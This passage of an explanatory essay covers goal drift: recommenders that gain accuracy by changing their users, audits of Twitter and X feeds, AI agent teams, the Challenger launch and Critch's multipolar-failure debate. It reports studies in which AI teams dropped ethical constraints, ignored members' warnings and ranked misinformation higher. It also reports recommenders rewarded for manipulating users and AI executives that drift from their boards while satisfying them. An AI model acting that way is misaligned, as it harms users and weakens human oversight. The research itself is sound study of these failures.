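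A large enough penalty makes retraining settle, however strong the feedback is. If the coefficient were 1.2, for instance, a penalty of 1 would hold the share of outrage at 0.375.

A penalty can also improve a ranking. Suppose the app predicts clicks separately for each kind of video and ranks videos by those predictions. Repair tutorials have a stable signal of 0.4 and a coefficient of 0.2, while outrage videos have 0.3 and 0.6, as before. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 0.5 for tutorials and 0.75 for outrage, so outrage ranks higher despite its weaker stable signal. With any penalty above 0.8, tutorials rank higher.

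Engineers can measure the feedback coefficient by comparing three successive models. In the first example, the share of outrage rose by 0.3 and then by 0.18, so the coefficient is 0.18 divided by 0.3, or 0.6. This method fails if users' tastes are also changing for other reasons, because the result then combines both effects. The larger difficulty is getting anyone to adopt the penalty, since it makes the app's predictions too low and a manager who sees only clicks and accuracy would have little reason to approve it.

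### Gaining by changing the users

Ordinary retraining fits a model to each month's users without accounting for the model's influence on them. A system that did account for its influence could predict more accurately by changing its users. In the outrage example, each user either clicks or doesn't, and the average squared error is 0.3 − 0.2 × share². At the stable point, a share of 0.75, the error is 0.1875. If the app showed only outrage and predicted a click every time, users would click 90% of the time and the error would fall to 0.1. This is the lowest error the app can reach, and it occurs where the app changes its users the most. Perdomo and colleagues call a model with the lowest error on the data it creates performatively optimal, and show that it can differ from the stable one.

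*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's inputs, such as its users, that the algorithm itself causes. The paper notes that a recommender can become more accurate either by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It calls the incentive to change users hidden if the learning method doesn't act on it, and investigates what would reveal it.

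Researchers built a simulated news recommender that predicts which article a user will click. In the simulation, showing users a topic makes them more interested in it, and users who dislike the top article visit less often. The ordinary learning method optimised only the current prediction. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained 20 recommenders at once and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. Accuracy improved, but the users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Once accuracy passed 60%, recommenders trained with the outer loop changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained.

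The outer loop resembles the chatbot company's monthly tests, in which managers keep the version with the best numbers, however it got them. A version can win by giving better advice or by driving away the users who would have rated it badly. Krueger and colleagues built the effect of recommendations on users into their simulation, so it can't show how strong that effect is in real life. But it does show that choosing among models can favour those that change their users, even when each model is optimised only for its next prediction. To prevent this, they rotated the recommenders among separate populations so that none could benefit from its own influence. This worked in two simpler tests but not in the news simulation.

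Later work addressed the harder question of which changes in people are bad. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a recommender that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially dislikes conspiracy videos and would score the first one at −100. After that video changes his mind, he scores each further one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time will convert him whenever it expects more than two interactions, because the later scores outweigh the first.

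Judging everything by Bob's original preferences protects him in this case, but if he had arrived as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have worked to keep him one. Whether the influence seems harmful also depends on the story, since the same numbers could describe somebody who hates exercise until they take it up. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining a good outcome when preferences can change. They find that each either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system often cannot act. Their examples are theoretical, but they give reason to doubt that a company could avoid the problem just by choosing a better formula.

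### What clicks leave out

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), Lerman combines several of these ideas into one account of social media. Functional misalignment is a mismatch between predicting what people do, which platforms are good at, and serving what people want or need. Lerman attributes it to three mechanisms. First, clicks mostly record quick reactions, which are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements. Second, what a platform shows people changes what they do, and their behaviour becomes its next training data. Third, the resulting small effects can combine across millions of users into larger ones, such as hostility between political groups.

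Even a simple ranking can create this kind of feedback. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, in which people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. A song's popularity varied widely between identical versions of the site and was hard to predict from its quality. In the outrage example, every feed reaches the same outcome, but in MusicLab a few early downloads could decide which song became a hit. An observer who saw only one version might conclude that the system had been heading towards that song from the start.

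Lerman proposes a framework but does not test it, and accepts that researchers still disagree about whether social media causes poor mental health. The best evidence for the first mechanism comes from an audit of Twitter. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm selected, largely by predicting replies, retweets and other engagement. The other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

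| What users reported | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 higher |
| Partisanship | 0.24 higher |
| Hostility to the other political side | 0.24 higher |
| Their own feelings about the other side | 0.17 worse |
| Wanting to see tweets like these, all tweets | 0.06 higher |
| Wanting to see tweets like these, political tweets only | 0.18 lower |

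The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers usually vary, and most of these effects are small to moderate. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall but liked its political choices less. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm on, so time spent was a misleading guide to which political tweets people wanted.

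The researchers also built a third set from the tweets that each user said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's set, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Stated preferences are a proxy too, and a platform that ranked posts by them might show people more of what they already believed. The pool of about 20 tweets per user was too small to show whether this would happen.

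The audit is good evidence that engagement was a poor proxy. It doesn't show drift, because it compares two feeds at one moment, and the algorithm may have optimised for engagement in the same way for years.

### Lasting changes in users

Drift becomes more plausible if a feed has a lasting effect on its users. In the outrage example, users react only to the current feed, and their click rate would return to 0.3 if the outrage disappeared. If a year of outrage instead permanently raised that rate to 0.36, the feed would settle at 90% outrage rather than 75%. The end state would have changed even though the app's rule stayed the same and no engineer, manager or user had decided to change it. Perdomo and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that the same model always produces the same data.

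The best field evidence for lasting change comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, and paid them to stay on that feed for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the final survey.

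About 1,200 participants had used the chronological feed before the experiment. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged, and their views on policy and current events moved in a conservative direction by about 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also more likely to follow conservative accounts. Switching had no detectable effect on which party they supported or how warmly they felt towards each side.

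Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on political views. Turning it off doesn't undo people's choices about which accounts to follow, which helps to explain the difference. People who had switched to the algorithm would have seen 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts even in a chronological feed, because they now followed more of those accounts. But the researchers could not rule out that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were also easier to influence than other users.

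An earlier study provides contrary evidence. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Research on YouTube has found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests they were already looking for such material.

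Gauthier and colleagues' results could reconcile the two experiments. The Meta study tested removing an algorithm, and the X study also found that removal had almost no effect. If an algorithm influences people mostly when they first encounter it, an experiment that removes it later would miss the effect. This is still a hypothesis for Facebook and Instagram, because nobody in the Meta study switched from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one. X may also be unusual, because its algorithm favoured conservative posts and its effects may depend on its owner's preferences.

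The X experiment therefore supports one step in the argument for drift, that a feed can change its users in ways that persist after they stop using it. The experiment did not test the next step, in which those users' new behaviour retrains the algorithm and changes what it shows to others. It also does not show that X's goal changed, because an algorithm that pursued engagement throughout could have produced the same results.

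*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, 2024) came closer to observing a whole loop, though in a laboratory, through experiments with 1,401 people. In one, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and chose sad about 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers exaggerated this slight bias, choosing sad about 65% of the time. New participants who saw the AI's answers then became more biased towards sad. The effect was larger than when people saw other people's answers, partly because the AI had amplified the original bias and other people had not.

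No participant or researcher asked the AI to make this change, which passed from people to a machine and back to people. But the loop ran only once, and participants judged faces for a few minutes, whereas people may use a product for years. A stronger test would retrain the AI on the new participants' answers several times to see whether the bias kept growing or settled, as the share of outrage does in the example.

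### Whether companies correct bad measures

Companies have good reason to fix a measure that misleads them, but their corrections can leave harmful effects in place. Users who dislike a product eventually leave, and a platform that tracks who comes back should notice. Because platforms test their algorithms partly on whether users return, Milli and colleagues predicted that tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

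Companies correct some mistakes. The Meta team that trained a chatbot on heart emojis caught the unwanted goodbyes by looking at something other than the number it was trying to raise. Platforms can use surveys or buttons that let people reject a recommendation, but Milli and colleagues note that few users respond, so platforms still rely mostly on clicks and similar signals. Researchers are working on ways to combine both kinds of feedback, for example by counting a click only to the extent that it helps predict what users say they value.

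A company that deliberately replaces clicks with survey answers as its measure hasn't drifted by doing so. But the surveys will show what users want now. If years of recommendations have already changed what users want, the company will use the better measure to optimise its product for those changed wants. To tell whether this has happened, it will need some record of what users wanted earlier.

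## Why well-behaved parts can make a badly behaved whole

Measuring harm well doesn't help if nobody is responsible for acting on the measurement. At the chatbot company, no department's requirements covered the harm to the sister in the quarrel. Something similar can happen when AI models do the work, even if each model would have noticed the harm on its own.

### The composition principle

Developers mostly train and test AI models one at a time. Anyone who relies on those tests to judge a larger system assumes that if every part is aligned, the whole is too. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) calls this the prevailing assumption in AI safety research and argues that it is wrong. When agents take turns, each one reads what earlier agents wrote, so changing only their order can greatly change the result.

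Sensible choices can also add up badly. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, had AI agents send jobs to two simulated servers. In one test, nine jobs remained before the deadline. The larger server could complete six of them and the smaller one two, so if m agents chose the larger server and b chose the smaller, the number of jobs completed was

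min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)

In one experiment, nine agents each sent a request to either a larger or a smaller server. The larger server had just recovered from a fault, and every agent saw the same correct record of its recovery. In 24 groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that knew both capacities, all nine agents chose the larger server, which completed six jobs while the smaller one received none. Sending seven requests to the larger server and two to the smaller would have completed eight. With two other models, each agent received a different number without being told what it was for, and the agents then spread their requests more evenly and completed more jobs.

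A defender of the principle could reply that a good agent would have considered what the others would do, so these agents were faulty. But then no result could disprove the principle, because any bad result would count as proof that some part was bad. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* warns against inferring misalignment from outcomes, and compares the problem to negligence law, where courts judge an action by what people could have known beforehand. A fair test requires fixing a standard first, then measuring both a single model and a team of its copies against it.

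### A constraint that belongs to nobody's task

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, ran such a test on 12 tasks. In 10 of them, a client asked a consultancy for a profitable plan, in situations modelled on cases where American regulators had penalised companies. The other two involved building software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers gave each task to a single agent and to a team of agents with different roles, all running on the same model.

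The researchers scored the results on business value and on ethics. They judged the ethics of the consultancy plans against the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, so a low ethics score meant that a model had departed from its developer's specification. For the software, they counted false articles and missed sepsis cases.

Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 produced better business results than a single agent but scored lower on ethics. On the consultancy tasks, AI graders scored the single agent 2.92 points higher on ethics on a seven-point scale. Single agents refused more often, and refusals scored well on ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. When people rated 74 of the plans without knowing which came from teams, they also preferred the single agent's, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one person rated each plan, and the raters were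 not experts in ethics.

The way teams divide work is part of the explanation. When a manager splits a task into pieces, a constraint on the whole task may not appear in the instructions for any piece. In one run of the news task, a single agent wrote a formula that lowered the ranking of articles likely to be false, and 20% of its top 50 articles were misinformation. In the corresponding team, one agent wrote documentation that gave limiting misinformation as a goal, but another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false, and 88% of the team's top 50 were misinformation. The coding agent may have interpreted its task as listing articles for moderators to check. If so, the team failed because of a misunderstanding, not because it put views before accuracy.

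Some agents in the consultancy teams did notice the harm. Those with broad roles raised concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, usually didn't. Other agents ignored their emails about ethics and then stopped writing to them. On one task, a bank wanted more profit from customers who often paid late fees, many of them from poorer households and minority communities. The single agent refused and suggested fairer loans. The team proposed targeting areas with household incomes below $45,000, and responded to its members' concerns by adding paperwork to defend the plan to regulators.

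Shen and colleagues tested 90 consultancy teams of three to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and some with none, and found that team size and hierarchy had only small effects on the ethics scores.

A company that replaces a single agent with a team might therefore change its system's goals without anyone deciding to. That would fit the definition of goal drift, though the change would be sudden rather than gradual.

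### Whether a better model closes the gap

If teams behave badly because their members are imperfectly aligned, better-aligned members should help. Shen and colleagues tested this by comparing four cases: Opus 4.1 alone and in a team, and the newer Opus 4.5 alone and in a team. The gap in behaviour between the single agent and the team would stay the same if the newer model were more cautious by the same amount in both settings, and would shrink if its better behaviour helped specifically with teamwork.

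| Task | Team's ethics shortfall, Opus 4.1 | Team's ethics shortfall, Opus 4.5 | Single agent's gain from the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 | 0.066 |
| Sepsis | 0.154 | 0.007 | 0.024 |
| News | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.213 |

These scores run from 0 to 1. With the newer model, the gap between teams and single agents almost closed on two tasks but stayed the same on the third, the news task. The single agent also improved most on the news task, so a developer who tested only single agents would have found that result the most encouraging and missed the gap.

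The consultancy result is less clear than it looks. Single agents running Opus 4.1 already averaged 0.85 on the plans that people also rated, which left them little room to improve. A model that was more cautious everywhere could have narrowed the gap between single agents and teams because the teams had more room to improve.

GPT models showed little or no gap, but this doesn't mean GPT teams are safe. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, so its score had little room to fall. GPT-5 mini often failed to format its emails correctly, which made its teams less effective than a single agent. The researchers also graded GPT models against OpenAI's published rules and found differences in only some scenarios, including one of 1.4 points on the lending task.

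### Diffusion of responsibility

People often do less about a problem when others could also deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard someone who seemed to be having a seizure in another room. Of those who believed they were the only witness, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others could hear it.

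Some theorists use "diffusion of responsibility" to mean that more than one party is to blame for an outcome, whereas psychologists use it to describe an effect on whether anyone acts. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) gives the example of two factories on a river whose fish die only if both factories pollute. If both do, each could have saved the fish by stopping, so both are responsible.

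*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied whether AI agents that would prevent a harm when working alone fail to prevent it in a team. It reused the sepsis and news tasks from the earlier study. In the standard team, a manager split the work into eight pieces and gave one to each of eight coders, who shared files but couldn't message one another.

The sepsis program had to decide whether to treat or discharge each of 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. If the program treated n patients, the average cost in dollars was

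500 + 35n

The agents' task was to produce a program that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of $1,445. Keeping to the budget meant treating no more than 14, which would miss at least half the cases. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them.

The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. So neither a model's general ability nor its behaviour in a team on one task shows how well it will behave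 in a team on another.

To find out why, the researchers had an AI model read each run's transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen it fail patients, and tried to fix it. The model had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgements, but it had to support each positive finding with a quotation.

The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups disappears when they are compared at the same levels of some intermediate behaviour. They first measured the single agent's average lead over the team across all five models, then accounted for the three behaviours one by one.

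| Behaviours taken into account | Single agent's lead on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| None | 24.1 points |
| Testing | 18.4 points |
| Testing and noticing harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

Together, the three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. Most of the fall comes in the last row, but that row partly reflects missing tests, because an agent can't fix a failure that nobody has seen.

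On the news task, the same behaviours reduced the single agent's lead by only 16%, from 12.4 to 10.4 points, a change that was not statistically significant. Agents in the standard teams discovered harm in about 7% of news runs, compared with 27% of sepsis runs. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good candidate for explaining the sepsis gap, but something else must explain most of the news gap.

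Even the sepsis result doesn't prove that testing and fixing made programs safer. The researchers randomly assigned runs to teams or single agents, but the agents decided whether to test the program. Agents that were more careful from the start might have been more likely both to run tests and to design a cautious program.

Keeping to one's own task can also be good behaviour. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can cause harm too. The sepsis teams failed because nobody's instructions covered the finished program.

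### Safety leads and safety documents

Srinivasan and colleagues compared several remedies, and the one that worked best had two parts. The manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and free to change any file. Before dividing up the work, the manager also wrote a safety document stating what the whole system had to achieve, then gave it to every coder.

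| Arrangement | Gain over the standard team, sepsis | Gain over the standard team, news |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |
| Safety lead only | 26.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Safety document only | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |

The safety lead and the document seem to work differently. Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it accounted for 76% of the lead's benefit on the sepsis task but only 6% of the document's. The document probably made coders more cautious within their own pieces of work, which would explain why combining it with a lead helped more than either did alone.

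The researchers had specialist reviewers, other coders or the manager approve each piece of work, but this did not reliably help, even when they looked specifically for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling all eight coders that they were personally responsible for the whole system also did not reliably close the gap. This fits diffused responsibility, since coders who share a duty can still leave it to one another.

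But a higher safety score isn't always better. A program that treated every patient would catch every case but cost $4,000 per patient. The combined remedy made sepsis teams more cautious on average than a single agent. On the news task, the remedy closed only about two-thirds of the gap, and teams of Opus 4.6 remained 8 points behind.

The idea also worked on the consultancy tasks with Opus 4.1. The researchers added an ethics lead who stood outside the usual chain of command and had authority over the team, and the team's plans then scored higher on ethics than a single agent's.

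Dividing work can even make a system more reliable than its members. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system in which the agents that check work have access to different information from the agents that produce it. Software enforces this separation, so it doesn't depend on agents following an instruction. When the system received an impossible request for a literature review, it first tried to fabricate one, but over five attempts it moved towards refusing and suggesting alternatives. By contrast, the reviewers in Shen and colleagues' software teams often just ran existing tests and approved the work.

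### Separate agents for separate users

The agents in these teams all worked for one client. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such teams from societies, in which each agent can pursue its own objective even when that conflicts with other agents' objectives. When colleagues each send their own assistant to book the same meeting room, the assistants are closer to a society than to a team.

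Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested 77 such scenarios in four settings. They compared groups of agents, each serving one user, against a single coordinator that served everyone. The results below are for Claude Opus 5, with agents that could message one another. The percentages measure how close each group came to the best possible result. For the clinic, they measure how often the group both booked an urgent patient in time and found a new slot for the displaced patient.

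| Shared resource | Separate agents | Coordinator | A change that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | A lead agent that ranked jobs by value |
| Queue for a software release | 81% | 92% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | Stricter booking instructions |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user had a special request. Across the models tested, a coordinator honored the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

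The agents failed for several reasons. As groups sharing a computing budget grew from four to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. When callers to the clinic gave the facts about a patient over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had all the relevant facts in 80% of the cases where the patient missed the deadline. In the meal and trip scenarios, another agent had almost always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but the ordering agent often placed the order before reading the message.

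The remedies differed too. Letting only a lead agent place the order barely helped: 47% of previously failed Opus 5 attempts succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%. Having a lead helps when nobody has taken charge, but it doesn't ensure that the lead reads its messages before acting.

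These results concern how well groups perform, not whether agents follow their developer's specification. Each agent could have been serving its own user faithfully, since nobody had asked it to look after the other users. The coordinator received every user's request, so part of the gap reflects what the agents knew rather than how they behaved.

Agents that share a goal can still make the wrong choice together when each has only some of the relevant information. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which facts were divided among four agents. The facts they had in common favoured the wrong choice, while facts held by individual agents favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was almost always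 right.

### The *Challenger* launch

Human organisations failed in similar ways long before AI. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings that had stiffened in the cold.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the launch to the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat departures from their own standards as normal because nothing terrible has followed. Many people had instead blamed managers for knowingly taking a risk to keep to the schedule. Engineers had first found damage to an O-ring after a flight in 1981, although the design was not supposed to allow any. They analysed it and decided that the joint was still safe enough, and the shuttle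 flew again. Each successful flight made the next instance of damage easier to accept.

Vaughan also found that the division of work hid the problem, because senior managers mostly saw summaries in which the risk already appeared acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, Thiokol's managers withdrew it, and the officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute. Similarly, the consultancy agents' warnings about ethics often did not appear in the final plan.

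The comparison is limited because NASA's standards slipped over several years, whereas the AI teams started each task afresh. The experiments therefore show how teams lose a constraint or leave a problem to one another, but they can't show normalisation of deviance, which requires a history. The chatbot company has such a history, since its managers twice held back a popular version on the counsellors' advice and later managers stopped doing so. If each ignored warning was followed by good ratings and no visible disaster, the next one would have been easier to ignore. A goal can drift this way even if nobody breaks a rule. AI agents that learn from records of earlier work might drift similarly, like the models in Menon and colleagues' tests that inherited another agent's drift.

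### From AI teams to mixed teams

The experiments show that the composition principle can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary work. The researchers chose tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics or safety, and in the sepsis and news tasks no solution could satisfy both. They also treated the single agent's choice as the standard for the team, though a hospital might reasonably want a different balance between cost and missed cases.

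The evidence also comes mostly from one family of models. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on tasks from Shen and colleagues, so their study is not an independent confirmation. All three main studies had authors at Anthropic or support from its fellowship programme. *Worse Together* included other companies' models, and some of those models' gaps were larger. At the clinic, when facts about patients were scattered, separate GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded 57% of the time and a coordinator 93%.

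Models also differ in how they respond to other agents. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, told models that simulated colleagues agreed on a wrong answer. With two such colleagues, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of problems fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted the pressure. Yet Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of at least 12 points on the news task, so resisting peer pressure doesn't seem to be enough to stop a team from losing a constraint. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) treats pressure to conform as a separate cause of collective failure.

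None of these experiments included people as team members, though most combined systems do. The point about dividing work should still apply to mixed teams, because a constraint missing from everybody's instructions is easy to lose whether a person or a model does the work. Diffusion of responsibility is harder to predict in mixed teams. Researchers have observed it in groups of people and in some groups of AI agents, but a mixed group could be better or worse than either. A person might assume that the model has checked the result, while the model leaves the check to a human reviewer. But a person who distrusts the model might check more carefully.

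People and models may also judge their own contributions differently. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents working in pairs overrated their own responsibility for joint decisions, but less than people do. These judgements helped predict which people would compromise, but not which agents would. The study used only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and its results may not apply to pairs of a person and an AI.

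For the chatbot company, the safety lead would probably be a person with the authority to stop a release, and the safety document would list what the product must not do to users or to people like the sister. The lead would need to read each department's report and also test the finished chatbot in long conversations. This could be too much work for one person if AI agents produced new versions every day. Anthropic notes that today's institutions assume that oversight at human speed is enough.

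A company could test the idea by randomly assigning similar projects to mixed teams with and without a safety lead, then recording who tested the finished product and who acted on the problems they found. Some leads could be people and others AI agents. If human leads noticed more harms but AI leads tested more versions, the company might need both, with a clear rule about which could stop a release.

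## Competition between organisations whose AI systems follow instructions

Suppose the chatbot company appoints a safety lead who can stop a release, and the lead's testing delays each new version by two weeks. A rival without a safety lead releases first and wins some of the company's users. The company's managers respond by asking the lead to test only every second version, and a year later only the versions that look risky. Nobody at either company wants an unsafe product, and the AI models at both companies do what their managers ask.

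In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch argued that this kind of competition could eventually end people's control over the economy. Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, who both work on AI alignment, disagreed and debated the claim with him publicly.

### Critch's argument

The argument begins with the claim that some processes continue whichever people or machines carry them out. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It resembles Flint's optimising system, but its parts must also be able to swap roles. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to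 eat elsewhere than to turn back that friend alone.

Critch describes competitive pressure to produce as a control loop, because it corrects deviations much as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room. A firm that produces slowly or expensively either loses customers to faster or cheaper firms or copies those firms.

The next premise is that firms move faster when people check their AI systems' decisions less often. One board might review its AI's decisions every week, while a rival board reviews them once a quarter and closes its deals sooner. To keep up, the first board starts reviewing less often too. Human control therefore loosens across the economy, even though each firm's AI does roughly what its board asks.

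The strength of the pressure depends on how quickly slow firms lose out to competitors. One reader objected that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may turn against companies that automate too much. Critch also mentions research showing that competition has sometimes raised safety standards.

### The production web

Critch illustrates the argument with a story about software that helps managers run their companies so well that it replaces many of the managers. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, and within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers. They sell people cheap goods in great quantities, so nobody can show a court that they do harm. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or only keep them happy. By the time everyone agrees that something is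 wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up with their customers, whereas in the first, companies stop using banks. Every version ends the same way, which makes the idea of an agent-agnostic process clear. But because Critch wrote all the endings, this isn't evidence that a real economy would behave this way.

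Critch thinks there are two ways to intervene. Developers could give each AI a strong preference against pushing people aside, or governments and companies could reduce the pressure to produce. He thinks both are probably necessary, and compares the views behind them to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body at different levels.

### Where would a goal of production come from?

Kosoy replied that the stories describe ordinary misalignment. In her view, the management software fails to serve the companies that use it, so the remedy is better software. Critch's story gives her some support, because he writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which training had tuned for productive business practices.

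Kosoy accepted that AI systems serving different users could get stuck in an outcome that is bad for all of them. But she thought people could ask AI systems that served them well to help design more cooperative ones. She also argued that an uncooperative AI has a reason to become cooperative if there is even a small chance its peers will do the same.

Christiano asked how a goal of production for its own sake could arise if every firm's AI serves that firm's shareholders. Such a firm can still automate fully, trade at full speed and reinvest nearly all its income, so it need not lose to a firm that cares only about production. The difference is that it eventually hands its wealth to shareholders to spend as they like. Competition may therefore be a reason to expect firms to invest efficiently, but it isn't a basis for predicting what anyone will do with the proceeds.

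Christiano had similar doubts about the end of the story. He thought that if oxygen ran short, firms that served people would work as hard to secure it as they had to build factories. An AI chief executive that served its board would also explain where things were heading while the board could still act. And if the story's argument were sound, it should apply to people who trade with one another, yet he thought most of what people produce today ends up as things people want.

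Another reader questioned whether firms serve their shareholders even now. Managers usually try to raise the share price, which is only a proxy for what shareholders want. Someone who owns shares in a factory may also live downwind of its pollution. An AI that faithfully raised the share price could therefore harm shareholders even before competition made the problem worse.

### Boards that trade control for speed

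Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, an AI chief executive at first meets its board regularly, and these meetings improve its decisions. The board then finds that the meetings slow the company down, and tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Each company's board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it.

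The following invented payoffs show the problem for two companies. The first number in each cell is how well things turn out for board A, and the second is for board B.

| | Board B keeps its reviews | Board B drops its reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Board A keeps its reviews | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Board A drops its reviews | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each board gains a point by dropping its reviews, whatever the other board does, so both end up with 2 points when they could have had 3. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each AI follows its instructions in all four cells, so making the AIs more obedient would not help. The boards need an agreement that they can enforce, but Critch noted that antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, may be an obstacle.

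Christiano disputed that the AI in this story was nearly aligned. If it satisfies its board with each decision while moving steadily away from what the board wants, he said, it is a central example of the problem alignment researchers are trying to solve. Two boards with trustworthy AIs could drop their reviews and lose very little. Their payoffs in the table would rise from 2 each to at least 3, which would remove the dilemma.

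So the boards could escape either through a better agreement or through better AI. The researcher Rohin Shah similarly argued that the production web would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either problem. Critch agreed, but he and Christiano still disagreed about which problem more researchers should work on. Critch favoured cooperation between organisations, while Christiano favoured aligning individual systems.

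### Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times

Critch warned against treating a system that is almost perfectly aligned as if it were perfect. However many times one multiplies 1 by itself, the answer is 1, but

0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴

or about 4 in 10 to the 44th. This looks alarming, but its meaning depends on what each 0.9999 stands for.

Suppose each decision an AI makes has a 99.99% chance of serving the board, independently of the others. Over a million decisions, the AI would almost certainly make at least one bad one, but it would make only about 100 on average, and many companies would be delighted with that record. It would be a disaster only if a single bad decision could ruin everything.

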